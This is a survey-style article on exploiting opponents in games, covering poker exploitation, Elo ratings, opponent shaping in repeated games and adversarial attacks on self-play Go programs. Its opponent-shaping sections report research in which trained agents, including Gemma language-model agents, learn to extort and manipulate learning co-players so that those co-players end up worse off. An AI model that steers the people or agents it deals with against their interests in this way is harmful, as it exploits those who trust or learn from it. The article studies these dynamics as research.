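Larger games leave more room for mistakes. A poker player who folds the best possible hand loses money even to an opponent who hasn't noticed the habit. Equilibrium play profits from any choice that does worse against it than the alternatives, but many bad habits do just as well against it as good play. Kuhn poker, a tiny game with a jack, a queen and a king, has both kinds of mistake. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) calculated how many chips per hand equilibrium play wins from several players with fixed strategies, and how many the best response to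 each would win.

| Opponent | Habit | Equilibrium play wins | Best response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder | Never bets, and folds to every bet | 0.144 | 1.000 |
| Nit | Bets and calls only with the king | 0 | 0.250 |
| Maniac | Always bluffs with the jack and calls with the queen | 0 | 0.250 |

Against equilibrium play, bluffing with the jack earns the same on average as not bluffing. So the nit, who never bluffs, and the maniac, who always does, lose nothing by these habits until an opponent adjusts to them.

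In real poker, weak programs make enough outright mistakes for equilibrium play to beat them. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) tested a near-equilibrium program called CFR5 against seven others at two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. CFR5 beat all seven, by between 17 and 123 millibets a hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet size. But it could have won by much more. One of the seven, a failed experiment called A60, lost 2,170 millibets a hand to a strategy designed to beat it, far more than the 750 it would have lost by folding every hand. CFR5 won only 93 millibets a hand from A60.

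Even a real advantage can take a long time to show in poker. Johanson and colleagues estimate that a player who is better by 10 millibets a hand must play over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

### What it costs to exploit a weakness

An agent has to accept some risk to win more than equilibrium play would. If it plays paper with probability w and otherwise plays uniformly, it gains an average of 0.25w a round against the rock-heavy player. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, it loses an average of w a round, four times as much.

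The agent can do better by choosing more carefully which moves to drop. Scissors loses to rock, so it makes sense to drop scissors and keep some rock as protection.

| Strategy | Average against the rock-heavy player | Average against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 |
| Paper a third of the time, otherwise uniform | 0.083 | −0.333 |
| Rock one third, paper two thirds | 0.167 | −0.333 |
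| Always paper | 0.250 | −1 |

The rock-and-paper mixture earns twice as much as the simple mixture for the same risk. Poker is too large a game for anyone to find such mixtures by hand, but Johanson and colleagues found a way to compute them.

They first showed why a plain best response is unsafe. They built an approximate best response to each of the seven programs, typically from records of 5 million hands. Each one beat its target, often by a lot, but most did badly against the other programs. The six strategies built to beat the other programs all lost to A60, by between 48 and 557 millibets a hand, even though A60 was the easiest of the seven to exploit.

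Their alternative, restricted Nash response, uses a model of the opponent and a number p for how much to trust it. The agent plays an equilibrium of a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play anything. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a chance move at the start of the game that only the opponent sees. Setting p to 0 gives ordinary equilibrium play, and setting it to 1 gives a best response to the model.

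With the rock-heavy player as the model, the agent should play uniformly when p is below 2/3, use the rock-and-paper mixture when p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always play paper when p is above 8/9. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy wins more against the model than a restricted Nash response does without also being more exploitable.

In the hold'em experiments, the researchers chose p for each target so that the response's exploitability was about 100 millibets a hand in their simplified version of the game. The table gives winnings in the full game, also in millibets a hand.

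| Target | Near-equilibrium play | Restricted Nash response | Approximate best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 |

The best response to A60 lost to every other program by at least 305 millibets a hand, while the restricted response to A60 lost to four of them, by at most 45.

Johanson and colleagues ran a harder test, against opponents that nobody had modelled. They built an adaptive player that chose among four restricted responses according to how well each was doing, and entered it against two competition programs of unknown design. It won more from them than near-equilibrium play did. A player that chose among four best responses did poorly.

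### Exploiting without losing the guarantee

Restricted responses reduce the risk but don't remove it. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed that in some games an agent can exploit an opponent and still expect at least the value of the game, which some researchers had conjectured was impossible. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) explains that their method depends on "gifts", which are mistakes by the opponent that give an equilibrium player more than the game's value. The agent can then risk those gains to exploit the opponent.

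For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to the other three. If an opponent played it once, the uniform player would gain a point and could then safely play paper for one round instead of choosing at random, since that loses at most a point. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, so exploiting the rock-heavy player always puts the guarantee at risk.

More recent methods let the user set a limit on the risk. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies such a limit to every strategy the agent plays, including those it uses only to learn about its opponent. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, check the limit directly:

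1. The agent starts with equilibrium play and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations.
2. It treats a habit as real only once the evidence puts the frequency clearly outside the equilibrium range.
3. It builds a cautious model from the confirmed habits and computes restricted responses at several levels of trust.
4. It calculates the exploitability of each response exactly, and plays only responses within the limit.

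A wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings, but it can't push the expected loss past the limit, because the last step doesn't use the model. Li and Huang tested the method with a limit of 0.15 chips a hand against 24 flawed players of Leduc hold'em, a form of poker with a six-card deck and two betting rounds. It won 0.209 chips a hand towards the end of 800-hand matches. A strategy that played a best response to the same model half the time, and equilibrium otherwise, won slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04.

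The limit matters most against opponents who set traps. In one test, an opponent played badly until the agent adjusted, then switched to the best response to that adjustment. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand with the limit and 1.25 without it. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* also describes existing exploitation methods as often vulnerable to deceptive opponents.

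An agent this cautious gives up most of what it could win. A player who knew each opponent's strategy in advance would have won 1.169 a hand from the 24 players, more than five times as much. Small habits spread over many decisions are especially hard to confirm. Li and Huang estimate that it takes around a thousand observations to tell that an opponent makes a certain play 28% of the time rather than 10%. Of 12 opponents with such habits, the agent began to exploit one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000. In a short match, a cautious agent may therefore do little more than play its equilibrium strategy.

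### AlphaExploitem: training on bad players

A system can also be trained specifically to exploit weak opponents. Murgoci and colleagues started from AlphaHoldem, a poker program that learned by playing a league of its strongest past versions. Their agent, AlphaExploitem, also trains against players designed to be flawed, such as an overly aggressive "maniac", and a broader collection of its past versions. AlphaHoldem considers each hand separately, but AlphaExploitem has an extra network that processes earlier hands from the session, so it can adjust to its opponent.

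The main results come from Leduc hold'em, where Murgoci and colleagues tested the agent on the eight flawed players it had trained against and on twelve new ones. The figures below are average winnings per hand in big blinds, the standard betting unit.

| Strategy | Eight players from training | Twelve new players |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem without earlier hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
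| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Best response to each player | 1.53 | 1.92 |

An agent trained only by league self-play, in the style of AlphaHoldem, won about 0.5 from the players in the first column. Ordinary self-play was therefore enough to beat bad players, but training on bad players roughly doubled the winnings. AlphaExploitem's winnings fell by about half when the researchers hid the earlier hands, which is good evidence that it was adapting to its opponents. Its gains against new players also suggest that it had learned more than its training partners' habits, although the new players were mostly variations on the same styles.

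The evidence that this did not make AlphaExploitem easier to exploit is much weaker. It came close to breaking even with a fixed equilibrium strategy, but so would many exploitable players. In Kuhn poker, the nit and the maniac both break exactly even with equilibrium play, yet lose 0.25 a hand to an opponent who knows their habits. Murgoci and colleagues did not train an opponent to beat the finished agent, and they did little testing against players who change their behaviour during a session, as an opponent might do to exploit AlphaExploitem's adjustments.

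### Why the higher-rated player can lose

Rankings usually rest on Elo ratings, which give each player a single number. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the system predicts that the higher-rated player's average score, counting a draw as half a win, will be

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo rating system, a 200-point lead predicts a score of 76%. The formula assumes a transitive game, with no cycles. In a league with equal numbers of players who always choose rock, paper or scissors, everyone ends up with the same rating. Elo then predicts an even contest between a rock player and a paper player, but paper always wins.

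In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people play, which usually mix transitive and cyclic parts, are shaped like a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the variety of styles that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle because there are a great many ways to be mediocre, but few ways to play almost perfectly or to lose to everybody.

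"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the wide part can be extremely wide. In the proof, each Go strategy uses its early moves to signal an identity number. All the strategies contain the same table of who should beat whom, and after the signalling, the designated loser throws the game. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one enormous cycle, and Go leaves enough room for signalling to make that cycle at least 2^1000 strategies long. Nobody would play like this, so the proof shows what the rules permit but gives little information about the players an agent is likely to meet.

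Czarnecki and colleagues gathered more realistic evidence by collecting about 1,000 agents for each of several games, mostly search programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. They found the equilibrium among the agents, set aside the group of agents it included, and repeated the process with the rest. A large group means that many agents of similar standing beat one another in cycles. The groups were largest at medium skill and shrank towards the top and bottom. In Colonel Blotto, however, the groups kept growing as skill increased.

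Human games show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) analysed a billion games and found cycles were most common around the ratings most players have. *JiangJun* (2023) also found cycles were most common at middling ratings in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

If this picture is right, ratings predict individual matchups least reliably in the middle of the list, where most players are. They should be more reliable near the top, but only for the kinds of opponents that researchers sampled. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can find very weak strategies that still beat the opponents they trained against, and strategies of this kind have beaten Go programs with superhuman ratings.

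*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) proposes a rating system that can represent cycles. It gives each player two scores, which *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes as skill and consistency. The second score helps to predict who will beat whom, but two scores don't always give a clear ranking, and no single ranking is right when there is a cycle.

### A 55% win rate against GPT-4

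Language models have no long record of rated games, so researchers often report a win rate against a well-known model instead. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model trained by self-play won 54.76% of its games against GPT-4.

The small model was Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which played 1,000 games against itself in each of six games: Breakthrough, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice and Nim. Zhang and colleagues scored each action by how often the player who took it in that position went on to win. They trained the model first to imitate the actions that won more than half the time, then to prefer them to the rest. They tested it in about 100 games of each type against each of four opponents, counting a draw as half a win.

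| Opponent | Win rate before training | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.40% | 54.76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.09% | 64.84% |
| Random moves | 52.44% | 70.15% |
| Tree search | 5.75% | 10.57% |

The two columns are strong evidence that training helped, since the same model did much better against the same opponents. Self-play also worked better than training against opponents that moved randomly or used tree search. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the more varied and balanced experience that an even match provides.

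The 54.76% figure on its own shows much less. The "GPT-4" in the study was a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, which was a year and a half old when the paper appeared and had no special training in these games. The margin was also small. If the roughly 600 games were independent, the uncertainty from chance alone would be about four percentage points either way. The average also includes win rates of only 45% in Kuhn poker and 37% in Nim.

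The results against the other opponents better show how well the trained model played. It still failed to win about 30% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. Tree search, which chooses moves by simulating possible continuations and needs no training, beat it easily and won every game of Connect Four and Nim. Training improved the model's results against tree search only slightly, and mostly in Kuhn poker. In the other five games, its average rose from 2.7% to 3.7%.

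The trained model also did not always win more often against weaker opponents. In Kuhn poker, it won 45% of its games against GPT-4 but only 35% against random moves. This may be partly because the share of hands won is a poor measure of poker skill, since a good player can fold often and still win more chips.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on three games it had not trained on, against an opponent that moved at random. Its average win rate rose from 65% to 73%, though it got slightly worse at a blind auction. Most of the improvement came from the prisoner's dilemma, where its win rate rose from 37% to 60%. Win rate is an odd measure for that game, because a player comes out ahead only by confessing when the other does not.

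## Can a trained agent steer opponents that are still learning?

Researchers have trained agents that steer learning opponents in small repeated games, often leaving the opponents worse off. The exploiters in the previous section took advantage of mistakes their opponents were already making. Because a learning opponent's experience changes how it plays later, an agent can also give up points early to teach it a habit, then exploit that habit. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Shaping can also teach an opponent to cooperate, so whether it does harm depends on what the shaper gains from the behavior it teaches.

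### What a player can secure by committing first

The usual benchmark for this kind of profit is the Stackelberg value. This is the highest average payoff one player, the leader, can get by announcing a strategy it cannot change, after which the other player chooses a best response.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. In one version, both score 2 if both swerve, and both score −5 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver scores 1 and the other scores 3. If one driver commits to going straight, the other can only score 1 by swerving or −5 by going straight, and so swerves. The driver who committed then scores 3, which is the Stackelberg value and the highest score in the game.

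A leader, the player who commits to a strategy first, can always do at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium, and often better. But committing first brings no advantage in a two-player zero-sum game, because the leader's best payoff (the Stackelberg value) equals the value of the game.

A leader doesn't have to announce its strategy if the other player is learning. It can play the same strategy every round and let the learner work out the best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, this earns the leader almost the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, meaning one whose average regret shrinks to zero over time.

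The leader still has to know which strategy to commit to. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that a leader can find this strategy through repeated play, but the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially with the size of the game. The guarantee also fails against several learners at once. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a leader facing two no-regret learners gets less than the Stackelberg value.

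### Learners that give away more

Deng and colleagues also showed that a player can earn more than the Stackelberg value against some common learning algorithms. These "mean-based" algorithms nearly always choose the action that would have earned the most so far. They include Multiplicative Weights, Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader and EXP3, all of which are no-regret algorithms.

In their example, the leader picks a row and the learner picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the learner's. The 0.01 represents an arbitrarily small reward.

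| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which gives the leader a payoff of 2. But if the leader commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the leader loses 2. If the leader plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives the leader an average above 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

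Now suppose the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The table shows how much the learner would have earned by then from each column.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that follows these totals plays Left for about 505 rounds and Right for the remaining 495. The leader collects about 990 points, or nearly 1 a round. Middle is the learner's best response throughout the second half, but the learner avoids it because it scored so badly in the first half.

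This learner has no regret by the ordinary measure, because it scored about 0 in total and would not have earned more by playing any single column every round. Swap regret is a stricter measure of how much the learner would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Here, the learner would have gained 495 points by playing Middle every time it played Right.

Deng and colleagues proved that if the learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the leader cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. The same limit applies against ordinary no-regret learners in zero-sum games and in games where the learner has only two actions. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) adds that a learner needs low swap regret to guarantee this limit in every game, because any algorithm without it lets the leader average more than the Stackelberg value in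 at least one game.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to convert a no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret, so designers can build in this protection. But *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) warns that the leader's advantage may fade very slowly, and that learners need stronger properties in games where players hold private information or move in sequence.

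### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

A player can also exploit a learner without changing strategy. The best-known example comes from the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson, who studied a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely. If both players cooperate, each scores 3 points, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force the following relation between the two long-run average scores, whatever the other player does:

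extortioner's score − 1 = χ × (victim's score − 1)

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. When χ is 3, the extortioner gains three points above that payoff for every point the victim gains above it. One strategy that enforces this ratio depends only on the previous round.

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
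| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

The victim does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then stops cooperating with probability 2/13 a round and starts again with probability 7/26. These balance when the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, which gives average scores of

- extortioner: (7 × 3 + 4 × 5) / 11 = 41/11 ≈ 3.73
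- victim: (7 × 3 + 4 × 0) / 11 = 21/11 ≈ 1.91

The extortioner ends up 2.73 points above the mutual defection payoff and the victim 0.91 above it, which is the intended ratio of three to one. The victim would prefer 3 points each but can't achieve that alone. Always defecting would reduce its score to 1.

Press and Dyson simulated victims that made small changes to their strategies whenever doing so raised their own scores. With an extortion factor of 5, every simulated victim ended up cooperating fully, which gave the extortioner a score of 3.94 and the victim 1.59. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens, though they did prove that remembering more rounds would not help the victim. A very high extortion factor lowers the victim's best score towards 1, which leaves it little reason to cooperate.

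Extortion works only on a victim that evaluates whole strategies by their long-run scores. For a no-regret learner that compares single moves, defecting scores higher whichever move the opponent makes, so the learner would come to defect. It would escape the extortion but score only 1 instead of 1.91.

A victim that understands the scheme can also refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope that the extortioner will offer better terms. This fails if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch".

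### When extortioners meet each other

Two extortioners with a factor of 3 score 1 each when they play each other, the same as if both had always defected. Each one's gain above 1 has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero.

This makes it hard for extortion to spread. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) simulated populations in which players copied successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones. Extortion did well only in populations of about ten players or fewer. In larger populations, extortioners sometimes broke up groups that always defected, but more cooperative strategies then replaced the extortioners. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) similarly found that evolution favoured generous strategies.

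Part of the explanation is that extortioners win matches without earning many points. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), Dyson pointed to a tournament in which an extortionate strategy won many of its matches but had a low total score, while a generous strategy did the reverse. A developer who selected agents by win rate would have picked the extortioner.

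Extortion did much better when Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated two separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes inside them. Extortioners then never met their own kind. If the microbes adapted faster, the hosts evolved to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus. As with the Stackelberg leader, the side that changed more slowly had the advantage.

Experiments with people gave mixed results. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) found that extortionate programs outscored each of their human opponents but earned less than generous programs. People withheld some cooperation to punish the extortion, even though this reduced their own earnings. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, the extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one when the games were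 long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. People may be less willing to give up earnings to punish an opponent that cannot feel the punishment or learn from it.

### LOLA: anticipating the opponent's next update

Press and Dyson worked out extortion mathematically, and later researchers built agents that learn to shape their opponents. These methods start from the naive learner, which improves its policy as if the other player's policy were fixed. Two naive learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting in every round.

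Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' expected long-run rewards. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead adjusts θ₁ to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂)

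Here Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, and η sets its size. The step depends on θ₁ because the opponent learns from how the first agent plays. LOLA differentiates through the step, which means it calculates how a small change in the first agent's policy would alter what the opponent learns next. For example, if the first agent cooperates only after the opponent has cooperated, the opponent's next update will move towards cooperation, and the first agent will benefit.

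Foerster and colleagues tested this in a game where each player got −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator −3. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, compared with −1.98 for two naive learners. In 81% of runs, the LOLA agents learned tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, it averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, both better than the average for two naive learners.

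LOLA normally needs access to the opponent's policy parameters. The researchers also tried estimating them from the opponent's behaviour in the Coin Game. In this game, an agent scores 1 for picking up any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin is its colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had access to the actual parameters. With estimated parameters, this fell to about 60%, not much better than naive learners, which picked up coins indiscriminately.

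A LOLA agent also assumes that its opponent is naive, which is wrong when the opponent is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself, and proposes a version that removes this inconsistency. *LOQA* (2024) says that another successor, SOS, blends LOLA with a more stable learning rule that has strong convergence guarantees.

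The mistaken assumption can be disastrous in the game of chicken. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) found that LOLA agents learned to go straight to make the other driver swerve. This worked against most learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 in a version where each driver scored −100 for a crash.

### M-FOS: treating the opponent's learning as a game

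Lu and colleagues proposed an alternative called M-FOS, which works without information about how the opponent learns. It treats the whole learning process as a larger game in which each move is to choose a policy and play a full episode with it. The opponent then updates its own policy. M-FOS uses ordinary trial and error to maximise its total reward over 100 such updates, whereas LOLA accounts for only the next one.

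They trained M-FOS with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and separately with a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes a population of networks and keeps the best. The table gives M-FOS's average score, then its opponent's, in the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before.

| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
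| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-FOS | −1.01, −1.01 | Not reported |

For each opponent, Lu and colleagues report the better result as their headline figure, which for LOLA was heavy exploitation. But the PPO version cooperated with LOLA. The same objective therefore led to reciprocity or exploitation depending on how thoroughly the training searched for an advantage.

The naive learner scored −2.14, worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. M-FOS played tit for tat until the learner became cooperative, then kept switching between extortion and defection faster than the learner could adjust. When the researchers let the opponent see M-FOS's next policy and compute a best response, M-FOS settled on something close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategy. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that M-FOS had no prior knowledge of that strategy.

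Two M-FOS agents learned to reciprocate with the help of a training schedule that started them against naive learners and gradually moved them to playing each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS could also see its opponent's full policy, which a real opponent would rarely reveal. It did not have this access in the Coin Game, but still scored 44.26 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.62. Two M-FOS agents playing each other scored 20.56 each, compared with 4.25 each for two PPO learners.

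### Shaping by language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this approach to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and chose each move by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D". They played five episodes of 20 rounds each. The naive learner updated after every episode, while the shaper updated only after all five. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of past outcomes.

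After training, each pair played 100 test games. The table gives average scores per round. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects while the other cooperates scores 4 instead of the usual 5. In the stag hunt, two players score 4 each if they hunt a stag together and 1 each if they both hunt hares.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
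| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the game of chicken, the shaper got almost exactly the Stackelberg value of 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, it scored more than 3.67, the maximum that Press and Dyson's extortion formula gives with these payoffs. The victim cooperated almost every time while the shaper defected, even though always defecting would have earned the victim at least 1.

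Results this lopsided also indicate a weak learner. In matching pennies, the shaper showed heads and tails about equally often, so its opponent could have broken even by always showing the same side, but the opponent lost nearly every round. Because matching pennies is a zero-sum game, a no-regret learner would not have kept losing like this in the long run.

The same method produced cooperation when the shaper gained more from it. Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6 and left its opponent's payoffs unchanged. The two then cooperated almost all the time, and the opponent scored 2.86, compared with 1 for mutual defection.

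A naive learner given a similar count of outcomes from the current episode gained no reliable advantage, so the extra information in the shaper's prompt does not fully explain the shaping. Shapers also succeeded against opponents that started with different levels of cooperation. But the researchers trained a new shaper for each of these opponents and often adjusted its training settings, so they did not show that one shaper could handle an unfamiliar learner. They tested only one small model, in games with two possible moves where the players could not talk to each other.

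### Learning within a single game

The Gemma experiments shaped opponents through updates to their weights. Many deployed language models have fixed weights but can still adapt during a conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied whether another agent can exploit this kind of learning. Its experiments used small sequence models, which are related to language models but process the history of a game instead of text.

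The researchers took the process apart in three steps, using a prisoner's dilemma that lasted 100 rounds:

1. They trained an agent against random opponents with fixed strategies. It learned to work out each opponent's strategy during the game and move towards a best response.
2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, pushing it to cooperate on unfair terms.
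3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, and further training reinforced the change.

The last step turned out very differently from a match between two players using Press and Dyson's extortion strategies, who hold each other to the payoff for mutual defection. Those players' strategies are fixed, so neither can respond to the other's pressure. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained could still adapt, both during a game and between games.

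Agents learned to cooperate without separate training steps when they played half their games against another learning agent and half against random fixed opponents, without being told which was which. They ended up defecting when the researchers removed that uncertainty, either by identifying the opponent at the start or by leaving out the fixed opponents. This suggests that a varied training pool can encourage cooperation as well as robustness, though the experiments covered only one two-player game. An extortioner with a fixed strategy could still exploit an agent that adapted in this way.

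## How hard are self-play agents to exploit?

Once an agent has finished training, an attacker can no longer influence what it learns. But the agent also stops adapting, so the attacker can practise against it for as long as computing resources allow. Researchers have found many self-play agents easy to exploit this way, including Go programs far stronger than any human. Defences have made the attacks less reliable and increased the computing they require, but none of those tested in Go has stopped attackers who trained against the finished defence.

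### Opponents that won by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) attacked simulated robots that had learned to compete by self-play. They froze each victim's policy and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new policy against it. This new policy is called an adversarial policy because it is trained to beat one particular agent, and it may be useless against any other. The adversarial policies were trained for less than 3% as many steps as the victims.

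In one of the games, a runner tries to cross a line while a blocker tries to stop it. Ordinary blockers trained by self-play stopped the runner in 47% of rounds. The attacker stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. It collapsed and thrashed about on the floor, and the runner fell over even though nothing was in its way. An attacker playing goalkeeper used the same trick against a penalty taker. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the round, the attacker knelt in a stable position instead.

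Gleave and colleagues then hid the attacker from the victim by feeding the victim a fixed starting position for its opponent instead of the real one. The blinded victims did worse against normal opponents but much better against the attacker. This shows that the attacker had been winning because the sight of its strange posture disrupted the victim's movements, since blinding the victim would not have helped against physical obstruction.

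Training the victims against an attacker made them resistant to it, but a new attacker trained the same way beat them again. The attacks worked poorly in sumo matches between simple four-legged robots, which have fewer joints to contort. All these agents moved less capably than a human would, so it remained possible that they were exploitable only because they weren't very good.

### An attack on a superhuman Go program

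Tony Wang and colleagues tested that possibility in 2023 on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually a 19-by-19 grid, and try to surround more territory than the opponent. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

The attacker could place stones or pass, like any player. During training, it could also query KataGo's network to predict how KataGo would reply, but it had no access to the network's weights. Its own network had about 1 million parameters, compared with 47 million for KataGo's. The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the rule forbids KataGo to pass while it has legal moves outside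 its own territory. Further training then produced a more interesting attack.

In this "cyclic" attack, the attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the attacker gradually encircles from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but keeps predicting a high chance of winning until long after it has lost them. The attacker won 97% of its games against a KataGo network from June 2022.

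The attacker plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, a superhuman player that beats those amateurs. This is the same kind of cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. A ranking based on games against ordinary opponents would have put KataGo at the top without revealing this weakness.

### Search visits, and three ways to measure robustness

KataGo plays better the more it searches before each move. In this search it explores possible continuations, using its network to suggest moves and judge positions. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later defence experiments by the research institute FAR.AI, defines a program's "visits" as the number of moves it evaluates in the search. A KataGo network from late 2023 reaches a superhuman level at around 64 visits, so too little search cannot explain an attack that works at 4,096. The original attacker still won 72% of its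 games when KataGo had 10 million visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, set out to make Go programs resist such attacks, and proposed three definitions of success:

- **Human robustness.** The program never makes a game-losing blunder that a human of ordinary skill would avoid.
- **Training-compute robustness.** Training an attacker that wins some chosen share of games takes a lot of computing, even though the attacker may search no more per move than its target.
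- **Inference-compute robustness.** The program's results against an attacker improve quickly when it searches more.

Training-compute robustness has an upper limit. Anyone who repeats KataGo's whole training run gets a program that should win about half its games against KataGo, so reaching a 50% win rate never takes much more compute than training KataGo did. The important figure is how much compute the most efficient attack needs relative to that limit. Researchers can find only an upper bound on this figure, because someone may later discover an attack that needs less.

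Tseng and colleagues judged the benefit of extra search by comparing how much search the program needed to beat an attacker with how much it needed to beat a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. If the program needs more search to beat a weak attacker than to beat this superhuman copy, the extra search is not correcting the mistake that the attacker exploits.

### Teaching KataGo the old trick

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training against the cyclic attack in December 2022. He started a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions where the attack was under way. *Early adversarial training*, another page of the project's website, reports that a May 2023 network trained this way beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games without any search. Later networks never lost to it.

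Each time, however, researchers could train an existing attacker further against the new network and win again. The table gives the results for the retrained cyclic attackers.

| KataGo network | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
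| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

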